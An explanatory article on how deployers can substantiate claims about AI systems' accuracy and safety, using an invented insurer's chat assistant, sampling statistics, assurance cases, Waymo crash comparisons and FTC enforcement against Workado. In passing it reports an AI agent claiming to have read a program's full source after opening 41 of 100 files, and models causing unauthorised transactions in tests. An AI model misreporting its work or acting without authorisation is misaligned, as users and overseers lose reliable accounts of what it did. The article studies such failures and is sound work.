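# Claims about deployed AI systems: what evidence they need and how a deployer can supply it

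## What a runtime claim is and who makes it

A runtime claim is a statement about an AI system's capability, reliability or safety that reaches users while the system is in use. The system may make the claim itself, as when a chatbot writes that it is 90% sure of an answer, or the people who run it may make the claim in an advertisement or on the screen around the chat window. A user who believes the claim may behave differently, for example by not calling a human adviser or not checking the small print. A runtime claim may or may not be backed by a checking mechanism, such as an auditor's certificate. *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, a guidance page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covers only statements about an AI system or one of its parts that have such backing.

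Take a home insurer, invented for the purpose, that puts an assistant in its app. The assistant holds 200,000 conversations a month with policyholders, who ask what their policy covers, how to report damage, and what to do about a wet ceiling or a smell of gas before anyone can get there. Customers meet three claims about it:

- Claim A, on the screen: "My answers about your policy are 98% accurate."
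- Claim B, in conversation: "I have read all 12 documents in your file."
- Claim C, in the terms of use: "Dangerous advice occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations."

### The model, the system and the companies behind them

The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that its developer has trained on large amounts of text and that writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The insurer buys access to the model from a provider, the organisation that develops the model or system. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and offers it to its own users.

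The law divides these roles slightly differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority outside private life, and a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. An insurer that brands the assistant as its own might therefore count as the provider of the system, while another company remains the provider of the model. The Act calls a company that builds a model into its own system a "downstream provider". For questions of evidence, it is enough to distinguish the organisation that made the model and tested it in general from the one that put it in front of these particular customers.

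A claim about the insurer's assistant is a claim about a configuration, because one model can behave very differently depending on what the insurer adds to it. The configuration is everything that fixes how the assistant behaves: the model version, the written instructions the model receives before each conversation, the tools it can use, the data sources those tools reach, the filters that block some answers, and the software that serves the assistant.

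OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contains a good example. OpenAI gave several models deliberately awkward office tasks and recorded how often they did something unwanted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a 38.0% rate of unauthorised transactions. Without any change to the model, adding a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop and ask the user, reduced the rate to 7.4%. For Astra, the same policy reduced the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, so a deployer can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help the next as much.

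According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, a deployment claim should identify the system and model versions, the tools, and the operating domain (the users, tasks and conditions to which the claim applies). The insurer's three claims identify almost none of this.

### Who is speaking

Claim B comes from the assistant. Nobody at the insurer wrote or approved that sentence; the model generated it during one conversation and may word it differently, or leave it out, in the next. Claim A is the insurer's, even though the word "my" makes it look like the assistant's. An employee wrote it, and every customer sees it regardless of what the model generates. Claim C is also the insurer's, though its number may well have come from a model provider, because an insurer has few means of its own to study dangerous advice before launch and providers publish many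 percentages.

The provider is thus a third source of claims, which reach customers through the deployer. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the provider's instructions to deployers must contain, including the expected level of accuracy, the metrics behind it, and any known circumstances that could affect it. Under the definitions that the Commission sets out, a provider's sales material also helps determine what a system is for.

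Someone who copies a figure can easily leave out those circumstances. Some of the error rates in OpenAI's card come from conversations that the company chose because its existing models handled them badly, and OpenAI warns that the rates do not represent average production traffic. A deployer that quoted one as the failure rate of its own product would probably make the product look worse than it is. Figures also change after publication. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after the card came out, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. A deployer still quoting the first scores after that date would have been using numbers that OpenAI had replaced.

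Claim C has a real precedent. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI-written patient summaries to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (a hallucination is content the model made up). The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's metrics were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company denied wrongdoing and reached a non-financial settlement with the attorney general.

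It is less clear whether the assistant's own sentences count as the insurer's statements. Philosophers call it proxy assertion when one party speaks and another makes the statement, as when a daughter delivers her father's message. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) asks whether chatbots work like this and finds difficulties. A proxy needs a principal, the party whose assertion it is, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious one. The insurer's assistant is an easier case because the insurer is an obvious candidate. But the account works only if the insurer has endorsed everything the system produces, and an insurer that prints "check important answers with our staff" under the chat window has arguably not done so. Legal responsibility for a chatbot's words is a separate matter and does not depend on settling this question.

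### What the claim is about

Some runtime claims concern a single answer, such as "I am 90% sure that your policy covers this leak." Claim B concerns a single task, the reading of one customer's file. Claims A and C concern the whole system and describe averages over thousands of conversations. Other claims concern what the system is, such as "I am a nurse" or, at the insurer, "I am a licensed adviser." Accuracy tests can't verify these, because the assistant is not a nurse however good its medical answers are. A professional register is the place to check them.

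Evidence for a claim at one of these levels gives little support to a claim at another. If claim A is true, roughly one in fifty answers about policies is wrong, but a customer asking about her leak doesn't know whether hers is one of them. A correct answer about her leak would also do little to support the 98% figure.

Claim A at least refers to something people can count. If the insurer had written "I understand your policy", a tester would first have to decide what counts as understanding. *Validating Claims About AI*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief, distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly (such as accuracy at arithmetic), from a construct such as intelligence, which it can't. The brief criticizes companies for often testing something narrow and then advertising something broad.

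### Why a model's statement is not an instrument reading

A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature through a fixed physical process that somebody has checked against a known standard. No such process links the sentence "I have read all 12 documents" to what the model has read. The model writes it the way it writes any other sentence, by working out word by word how the text should continue. The text so far may include a record of which documents the search tool returned, so the sentence may well be true, but nothing guarantees that it matches the record. In one case from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an AI agent reported reading a program's full source when its transcript showed that it had accessed 41 of 100 files.

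The insurer's own software could instead count each file as the assistant opens it and print "12 of 12 documents opened". The customer would see almost the same words, but they would be a measurement.

A model's description of how it did a task can differ from what it did, even in simple addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how a version of the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without those explanations to guide it.

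A model's self-description can still be useful evidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied where stated confidence comes from in three models whose internal workings can be inspected. They found that the model forms an evaluation of its answer around the time it finishes the answer, before any request for a confidence figure, and retrieves that evaluation later. When they replaced the stored pattern for a high-confidence question with one from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer were unchanged. The figure therefore has a cause inside the model, but it can still be inaccurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models predict their own success on 1,140 coding tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success, although most could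 distinguish the tasks they would solve from the others better than chance.

Researchers disagree about whether models can observe their own internal states more generally. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted patterns of activity that represent a known concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when the insertion was at the right place and strength. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even this is self-observation. They pushed four other models towards a concept using only ordinary prompt text, and the models frequently reported an insertion anyway, which looks more like a general sense that something is odd than self-observation. They could not run the test on the Claude models because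 outsiders have no access to the internals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the results so far mixed.

A deployer doesn't have to settle this argument, because an ability that works a fifth of the time under favourable laboratory conditions is no basis for a claim to customers. A true self-description may also involve no self-inspection. Lindsey points out that a model can correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) because its developers trained it to.

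### What a percentage needs behind it

Claims A and C are about rates. A rate is the number of times something happened divided by the number of times it could have happened. To calculate the rate in claim A, the insurer first needs ground truth, the correct answer to compare with the assistant's answer. For a policy question, that might be the verdict of two experienced employees consulting the policy wording.

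Ground truth depends on a rule for what counts as correct. Someone has to write that rule, and their choices can change the result. Suppose the assistant writes that the policy covers burst pipes but omits that cover lapses when the house stands empty for a month. One rule might mark that answer right and another might mark it wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared two ways of measuring a model's confidence. Its default rule marked an answer correct if the answer matched the reference or if either contained the other, while a stricter alternative accepted only exact matches. In some settings, choices of this kind changed which measure performed better.

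The insurer won't grade every answer, so it grades a sample to represent the rest, preferably drawn at random. If its staff grade 400 answers and find 392 correct, the measured rate is 98%. A different 400 would have given a slightly different count. A confidence interval shows how much the measured rate might vary because of which answers happened to be picked. It is a range around that rate, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 392 correct out of 400, the range is about 96% to 99%. At the same 98% rate, a sample of 50 gives a range of about 89% to almost 100%, and a sample of 4,000 gives 97.5% to 98.4%.

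The interval accounts only for chance. If the sample missed the hard questions, or the graders were generous, the range will make the system look better than it is, and grading more answers in the same way will narrow the range without correcting it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whose main example is automated driving, likewise argues that data from systems in use should be judged by whether anyone designed the measurement to support the claim, as well as by quantity.

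Claim A needs a graded random sample, and a few hundred to a few thousand answers provide much of the evidence. Claim B needs only the log of that one conversation, which records whether the assistant opened twelve documents and how much of each it read. Its average performance in other conversations is irrelevant to claim B.

Claim C is a rate like claim A, but a sample of the same size is nearly useless for checking it. If exactly one conversation in 100,000 contained dangerous advice, the insurer's 200,000 monthly conversations would include about two such cases, and a random sample of 400 would almost certainly miss both. Even if the rate were one in 1,000, a hundred times the rate promised in the terms of use, a random sample of 400 would have about a 67% chance of containing no dangerous advice.

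## Restating a claim so that it can be tested

Two testers could get different numbers for claim A, "My answers about your policy are 98% accurate", without either making a mistake. Suppose customers ask 1,000 questions, the assistant declines the 100 hardest, and 882 of its 900 answers are right. One tester divides 882 by the 900 answers and gets 98%. The other divides by all 1,000 questions and gets 88.2%. The claim's wording leaves open which total to use.

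*A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* proposes stating any measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. For claim A, the amount is a percentage, the concept is correctness, and the population is a set of answers that the insurer has not yet defined. A deployer also has to settle a few other things, because its system changes over time and customers rely on the claim after the test.

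### Filling in the terms

The insurer first specifies the configuration, because a percentage applies only to the version of the assistant that was tested. It can give each configuration a release number and record that number with every result. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a stricter method, in which a machine-readable record stores a safety claim with its metric, value, test conditions and a hash of the exact file tested. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The insurer can't compute a hash for a model that runs on the provider's computers, so for that part it relies on the provider's version label.

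The next step is to define the property being tested. "Accurate" might mean that an answer agrees with the policy wording, or that it matches what the insurer would actually pay. The two can differ if claims staff are more generous than the wording. The insurer chooses agreement with the wording because its staff can check that without waiting for a customer to make a claim.

The insurer should also write down what counts as an error before anyone sees the results. It decides that leaving out a condition is an error if the omission could change what the customer does, so an answer about burst pipes has to mention that cover lapses in an empty house. Refusals don't count as errors, but the insurer will publish the refusal rate beside the accuracy figure. Otherwise it could raise that figure by making the assistant decline more questions.

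The operating domain for claim A might be questions in English about what the standard home policy covers, asked by policyholders who have that policy. If the graded sample contains no landlord policies, claim A shouldn't include landlords.

Exposure matters most for claim C. Suppose one of the month's 200,000 conversations contains dangerous advice. The rate is then one in 200,000, half of what the terms of use allow. But suppose only 10,000 of those conversations, including the one with the dangerous advice, concerned an urgent hazard such as gas, electricity or a sagging ceiling. Among these customers, whom bad advice was most likely to hurt, the rate is one in 10,000. Both rates are correct, but the second is more relevant to a customer who smells gas.

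A threshold needs a confidence level, because a system that gets 392 of 400 answers right could well have a true accuracy of 97%. To claim "at least 98%" with 95% confidence, the insurer needs a test that a system below 98% would pass no more than 5% of the time. With 400 answers, that means allowing at most three errors. An assistant that is truly 99% accurate would pass this test less than half the time, but it would nearly always pass a test with 2,000 graded answers and up to 29 errors allowed.

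The period is the time the evidence comes from. A result for July to September describes only those months, and applying it to a customer in October assumes that nothing important has changed since.

Claim A has no comparator, which is another system or group whose performance is compared with the system's. If the insurer added "and more accurate than our call centre", it would have to grade both on similar questions and use the same rule for errors. Such comparisons easily go wrong, especially when they use existing data collected for another purpose.

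### Starting from the claim instead of the data

Most deployers have plenty of data before they have a well-formed claim. They have complaints, incident reports and logs, and it is tempting to see what these can be made to prove. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* argues for starting with the claim. Before anyone uses operational data to compare systems, they should write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the conclusion. The contract addresses five kinds of mismatch:

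- Construct: the recorded event differs from the quality that the claim is about.
- Exposure: the data give a number of failures without the number of opportunities to fail, or the opportunities are not comparable.
- Domain: the system worked under different conditions from those in the claim.
- Capture: organisations notice, define or record events differently.
- Governance: whoever holds the data also chooses the definitions and the comparator, and outsiders can't examine those choices.

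The main contribution of this position paper is its worked case of automated driving, where all five mismatches can occur in public data. The paper contains no new metric or statistical estimator, ranks no systems, and leaves turning the contract into a working protocol to later research.

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a human took over. The ratio of the two does not reliably rank companies by safety. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, and may well be safer. Companies also chose their own routes and vehicles, and the reports left out private roads, simulation and some testing elsewhere. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as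 Evaluation*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not comparisons between them. California has since changed its reporting rules, which also complicates comparisons over time.

The federal government collects crash reports, which are closer to what people mean by safety, but the reports don't include mileage. Suppose one operator reports 40 crashes and another reports 4. If the first drove 10 million miles and the second drove half a million, the first had 4 crashes per million miles and the second had 8. The paper also notes that initial reports may be incomplete or unverified, that several reports may describe the same crash, and that some companies learn more than others about what happened to their vehicles.

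### What a denominator adds

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) supplies the missing mileage for one operator. It counts the federally reported crashes of Waymo's robotaxis over 7.14 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with no human driver in the car or operating it remotely. The human benchmark uses crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, with each city weighted by how much Waymo drove there.

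Waymo's cars had four crashes with a reported injury, or 0.6 per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. That is 80% lower (95% confidence interval: 44% to 96%). Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 2.1 per million miles, 55% lower than the human rate of 4.68.

The human injury rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes, because about 32% of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate falls to 1.92, which is closer to Waymo's rate but still significantly higher.

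The choice of comparator can matter a lot when minor crashes are counted. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 16.5 crashes per million miles that involved any damage or injury. Compared with the national rate of 4.10 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, Waymo looks four times worse. Kusano and colleagues criticize an earlier study for making this sort of comparison. Waymo has to report any crash with any property damage, and in about half of its crashes the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers seldom report such minor crashes to the police.

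Better-matched benchmarks still give conflicting results. Waymo's crash rate was 57% higher than the rate in San Francisco police data adjusted for unreported crashes, though the difference was not statistically significant. It was 70% lower than the rate in a study that recorded human ride-hailing drivers with instruments in their cars, but that study also counted some kerb strikes that did no damage. Kusano and colleagues caution that nobody can draw a conclusion about minor crashes until the benchmarks improve.

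The injury result is better supported, but it depends on only four crashes. It combines several years of software versions and more than one type of vehicle, so it doesn't describe any single configuration. Some of the cars were empty, which lowers the chance of an injury. A low average could also hide a high rate for one kind of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a later analysis by Waymo's researchers, addressed this gap using 56.7 million miles of driving. The earlier study doesn't estimate rates of death or serious injury, which would take far more miles. All its authors worked for Waymo, the only party with the full mileage figures.

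More driving reduces some of this uncertainty. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that Waymo had recorded 13 crashes that triggered an airbag over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of 2024. Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had 78. The human figure is still more open to dispute because it is an estimate rather than a count.

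The insurer's complaints log has similar limits to the crash reports. If the assistant draws 30 complaints in a month and the call centre draws 300, the assistant may have handled fewer or easier questions, or customers may find it simpler to complain about a person whose name they know. A customer who is wrongly told that her leak is covered won't complain until the insurer rejects her claim months later, and even then she may not connect the rejection to the earlier answer. The log is still useful for finding faults, but to compare the two services, the insurer would need to grade a random sample of answers from each. It should save the records needed for this from the first day, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

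### Whether the test supports the claim

The evaluation contract covers comparisons based on operational data, but providers' claims more often come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more general way to connect a score to a claim, which the Stanford HAI brief summarises for policymakers. Users of this framework identify what is being claimed and what was tested, then judge whether the test result supports the claim. The further a claim goes beyond what was tested, the more evidence it needs.

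When a test directly measures what a claim is about, the remaining questions are whether the test covered all the relevant cases (content validity) and whether the result will hold in other settings (external validity). This is the case for claim A when the tester grades a random sample of the assistant's own answers.

Suppose the insurer hasn't graded any live answers and relies on the provider's report that the model scored 98% on a licensing exam for insurance staff. Customers' questions differ from exam questions, so the insurer also needs evidence that the exam score predicts accuracy with customers, which is called criterion validity. It could get this by comparing exam scores with graded live answers across several models. If the scores predict live accuracy well, the exam is useful even if nobody can say exactly what skill it measures.

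A claim such as "the assistant understands insurance" also needs construct validity. The tester has to say what understanding consists of, then show that the test covers those parts, that its scores agree with other tests of understanding, and that something simpler, such as memorised wording, doesn't explain the scores.

Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is reasonably direct evidence that a model can answer such questions. To claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general, a developer should also check the score against other measures, such as real graduate exams. The score is much weaker evidence of general reasoning, because it is unclear how much GPQA measures reasoning rather than specialised knowledge. Their framework also covers the consequences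 of using a score, for example whether an employer might replace staff with a system that is good only at multiple choice.

Both works tie evidence to a claim, but Salaudeen and colleagues also let a deployer start with an existing result and look for a narrower claim that it can support. An insurer with only the exam score could truthfully say, "The model behind our assistant scored 98% on this exam." That is less impressive than claim A, and customers may still read claim A into it. The evaluation contract is better at addressing exposure and who controls the data, which matter more once a system is in use. A deployer can sensibly use the validity questions for tests before release and the contract for live data.

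### Making a case that can survive doubts

Some claims need more than one test. Engineers who build aircraft controls and other critical systems organise their reasons in an assurance case, which *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides into claims, evidence and argument. A claim states a property of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments. The argument links the evidence to small claims, and the small claims to the main one. A strong case should be indefeasible, meaning that no remaining doubt could realistically overturn it, and reviewers should test it by arguing against it.

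For claim C, the insurer might put this under the main claim:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of dangerous advice covers the hazards that customers ask about | Review by gas, electrical and building specialists; past emergency calls | Nobody thought of a customer drying out a room with an indoor barbecue |
| When a customer mentions gas, ordinary software shows fixed emergency instructions instead of the model's answer | The program's code and its test results | The customer writes "rotten eggs" and never uses the word "gas" |
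| In all other conversations, the model gives dangerous advice rarely enough | Counts from live conversations | The graders miss some dangerous answers |

If any of these doubts is justified, the insurer has to fix the case or withdraw the claim. For instance, it might add "rotten eggs" to the rule and then search old conversations for other ways customers describe the smell.

Bloomfield and Rushby think that machine learning fits badly into this method. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they write that the people who build and assess a critical system must have "near-complete understanding" of how it works and what could go wrong. For conventional software, engineers can check that the specification meets the requirements, that the program follows the specification, and that any code that doesn't come from the requirements can do no harm. A language model has no such detailed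 specification, and most of what it can do is unrelated to home insurance. Its developers train it on examples, and nobody can tell by inspecting the trained model how it will respond to the next question.

Tracing how a model adds two numbers, as Anthropic did, falls far short of near-complete understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can understand, like the software that answers mentions of gas. They call this the "dependability" perspective. The "trustworthiness" perspective instead seeks assurance for the model itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They see merit in both and expect most systems to combine them.

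The insurer will probably have to combine a fixed rule with measurement, because its guard has the weakness that Bloomfield and Rushby find in self-driving cars. A guard that stops a car before it hits a pedestrian has to recognise the pedestrian, which usually takes machine learning. Similarly, a guard that recognises every description of a gas leak has to understand ordinary language, which is the job the insurer gave the model. A fixed rule can handle the most common phrases, and the insurer has to measure how the model handles the rest. An assurance case is still worth writing, because it shows which things the insurer knows from the design and which it knows only from counting results.

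### The three claims, rewritten

Suppose the assistant in use from July to September was release 4.2. The insurer could restate its claims like this:

- Claim A: "From 1 July to 30 September 2026, at least 98% of the answers that release 4.2 gave to standard home policyholders asking in English what their policy covers were correct. We have 95% confidence in this figure, from a random sample of those answers. Two experienced employees checked each sampled answer separately against the policy wording, and a third settled disagreements. We counted an answer as wrong if it contained an error or left out a condition that could change what the customer does. We did not count refusals, and we publish their share separately."
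- Claim B: "Before release 4.2 wrote this message, its document tool returned the complete text of all 12 documents listed in your file at the start of this conversation, and our software passed all of that text to the model."
- Claim C: "From 1 July to 30 September 2026, fewer than 1 in 100,000 of all policyholders' conversations with release 4.2 contained dangerous advice. We have 95% confidence in this limit. Advice is dangerous if a qualified safety reviewer judges that following it would expose someone to a risk of serious injury, whether or not the customer followed it. We publish the rate for conversations about urgent hazards separately."

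The insurer could test these wordings, though it may find that it can't support all of them. Claim C covers about 600,000 conversations, more than any team of safety reviewers will read. Claim B no longer uses the word "read", because a log can show that the text reached the model but not that the model took account of it. The claim also has no percentage or comparator, because one missing page makes it false.

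The full claim is too long for a phone screen, so the insurer can show a short version that links to it, as long as the insurer doesn't promise more in the short version than in the full one.

| Kind of claim | Example | Least evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one answer | "I am 90% sure that your policy covers this leak" | Graded answers to similar questions, showing how often the assistant is right when it states 90% |
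| Work done on one task | Claim B | A complete log of that task, checked against the list of documents |
| Average performance | Claim A | A random sample from the stated domain and period, graded under a fixed rule and large enough to clear the threshold |
| Rare harm | Claim C | A failure count over a very large known exposure, with evidence of how many failures the count misses |
| Comparison | "More accurate than our call centre" | Results for both sides on comparable cases, with the same definition of failure and a known exposure for each |
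| Broad ability | "I understand your policy" | A stated definition, several different tests that agree, and evidence against simpler explanations such as memorised wording |
| Identity or status | "I am a licensed adviser" | An entry in the official register |

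## How strong the evidence must be

The insurer can test its rewritten claims, but it must also decide how much evidence it needs before publishing them. In the United States, a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim about its product before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, enforces this rule. State regulators supervise most of what American insurers tell customers, so the insurer might never hear from the FTC, but the rule is still a useful standard for its three claims.

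### Evidence before the claim

The rule goes back to a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn product. Pfizer had advertised that the product would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin, and the FTC decided that the company needed support for such claims before making them, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The FTC reasoned that buyers shouldn't have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product works as promised, as BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) recounts. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, points out that an unsupported claim breaks the law even if it is true.

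A company can be penalised for a true claim if it lacked substantiation, meaning adequate evidence, when it made the claim. The FTC's policy statement on advertising substantiation (1984) explains why. A company that makes an objective claim also implies that it has good grounds for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew that the company had none. The company has therefore misled them about its evidence.

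Suppose the insurer puts claim A, its promise of 98% accuracy, on the screen on 1 July without having graded any answers. In September its staff grade 2,000 answers and find 1,980 correct. The claim was probably true from the start, but the insurer had no basis for it in July and August, and the September results can't replace that missing evidence. The FTC may still consider them when it decides whether the case is worth bringing, whether an earlier test was good enough, or how broad an order should be.

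### What raises or lowers the bar

The wording of a claim sometimes determines what evidence it needs. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests, and if its advertisement only implies a certain kind of support, it must have that too. A figure as exact as 98% arguably implies that somebody measured it.

When a claim's wording doesn't determine how strong the evidence must be, the FTC considers six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. The FTC's policy statement has no formula for combining them.

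If two of the insurer's employees each spend five minutes on every answer, grading 2,000 answers for claim A takes about 330 hours of staff time. Reading all 600,000 conversations for claim C, on dangerous advice, would take 20,000 hours at two minutes each.

The cost of supporting claim C is a poor reason to accept weaker evidence for it, because the insurer can avoid that cost by leaving the claim out. If the claim is false, a customer might trust bad advice about a gas leak, and even if it is true, it does little for a customer who smells gas and mostly needs the number of the gas emergency line.

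The FTC already holds health and safety claims to a stricter standard, "competent and reliable scientific evidence", as Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011) explains. The standard can be stricter still when a company calls something proven. The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Bristol-Myers Company, et al* (1983) required two well-controlled clinical tests before the company could advertise a painkiller as proven safer and more effective than others. For a claim that a painkiller had no side effects, it required only a reasonable basis.

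It is harder to say what evidence experts would consider enough for a claim about an AI system, because companies that deploy chatbots have no testing method as settled as the clinical trial is for drugs. Standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), though the law firm expects them to require information about how the model was trained and tested.

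### Workado's 98%

The case Crowell & Moring wrote about closely resembles claim A. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others. It also told customers that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

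According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado didn't build or train the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published the results.

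Workado took its 98.3% figure from the results on academic text and did no testing of its own, but it promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The operating domain also changed because the students had trained the model only on text from ChatGPT, while Workado advertised it for detecting text from several other systems.

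The FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025. It gave the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and an official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". The complaint gives more specific figures. If they came from a single test of 500 human-written texts and 500 AI-written ones, the tool would have caught 266 of the AI texts. To reach 74.5% accuracy overall, it would also have classified 479 of the human texts correctly, compared with about 250 by coin toss.

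So the coin comparison is fair for a marketer who only wants to know whether a detector will flag her AI-written copy, a use Workado promoted, but not for the tool as a whole. Both figures are far below 98%.

Workado applied a sound result to a different kind of material, for which the students had published much lower results. The insurer would make the same mistake if it displayed the model's exam score as claim A.

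The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or lacked substantiation when the company made it. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the settlement included no payment.

### What the Workado order requires

The FTC's final order, issued on 21 August 2025, allows Workado to make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content only if the claims are not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. The quality, amount and recency of that evidence must meet the standards of the relevant field. Workado must also weigh it against all other relevant and reliable evidence, so it can't rely only on the test with the best result.

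A deployer must hold this evidence when it first makes a claim and each time it repeats the claim. This could be demanding for a claim like A, which the insurer repeats to every customer who opens the chat window. A test from July might not be adequate in November if the insurer has switched models since.

Workado also has to keep the records that an expert would need to judge its evidence. For a test, these include:

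- the test plan, with the reasons for the chosen methods and metrics
- the test data, where they came from, and how many examples of each kind they contain
- how the company processed the test data, and how this differs from the processing of the training data
- what it did to keep training examples out of the test
- why the test data suit the ways customers are likely to use the product
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary results.

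Workado might have caught its error by trying to write down why research abstracts were suitable data for testing a marketing tool. Workado must also keep any evidence that casts doubt on a claim, including customer complaints, for five years after it last uses the claim. An insurer that followed this rule would have to keep any complaint about a wrong answer with the test results behind claim A.

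Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its products for independent testing. The FTC agreed that independent testing can be part of the evidence, but declined to require it because it considered the order sufficient without it. Workado can therefore test its own products, as long as it keeps the records and produces them when the FTC asks.

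The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. It binds only Workado, but other deployers can use the list of records as a guide to what the agency would want to see.

### Pieces Technologies

In Workado's case, anyone could compare the advertised figure with the students' results. The public record on Pieces Technologies, whose claim resembles claim C, contains no such comparison. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) disputes the company's advertised rate but doesn't give a more accurate one.

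Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement. Under the settlement, the company agreed to correctly disclose how accurate its products are and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them. The settlement runs for five years, though the attorney general can end it after one.

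Pieces announced that its product had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital patients' care, according to Fierce Healthcare. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 54 of these would contain a severe hallucination. To show that there were fewer, the company would have to check a very large number of summaries and know how many errors its checkers missed. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much of this work the claim required.

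### The FTC in 2026

The FTC still pursues false claims about AI, even though the current administration wants to remove obstacles to AI development. Holland & Knight (2026) calls this a "dual approach", in which the agency has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but not over false claims about what they can do. A month before the Workado order became final, the government directed the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The commissioners still approved the order 3–0.

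*"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) finds that scrutiny of misleading AI claims has, if anything, intensified since the FTC announced a group of such cases in September 2024. In May 2026 the FTC took action against three marketing companies over an AI-powered "Active Listening" tool. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts this as the thirteenth such case since 2024. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. A provider that exaggerates its model's accuracy to the insurer may therefore also face FTC action, even if no policyholder sees the figure.

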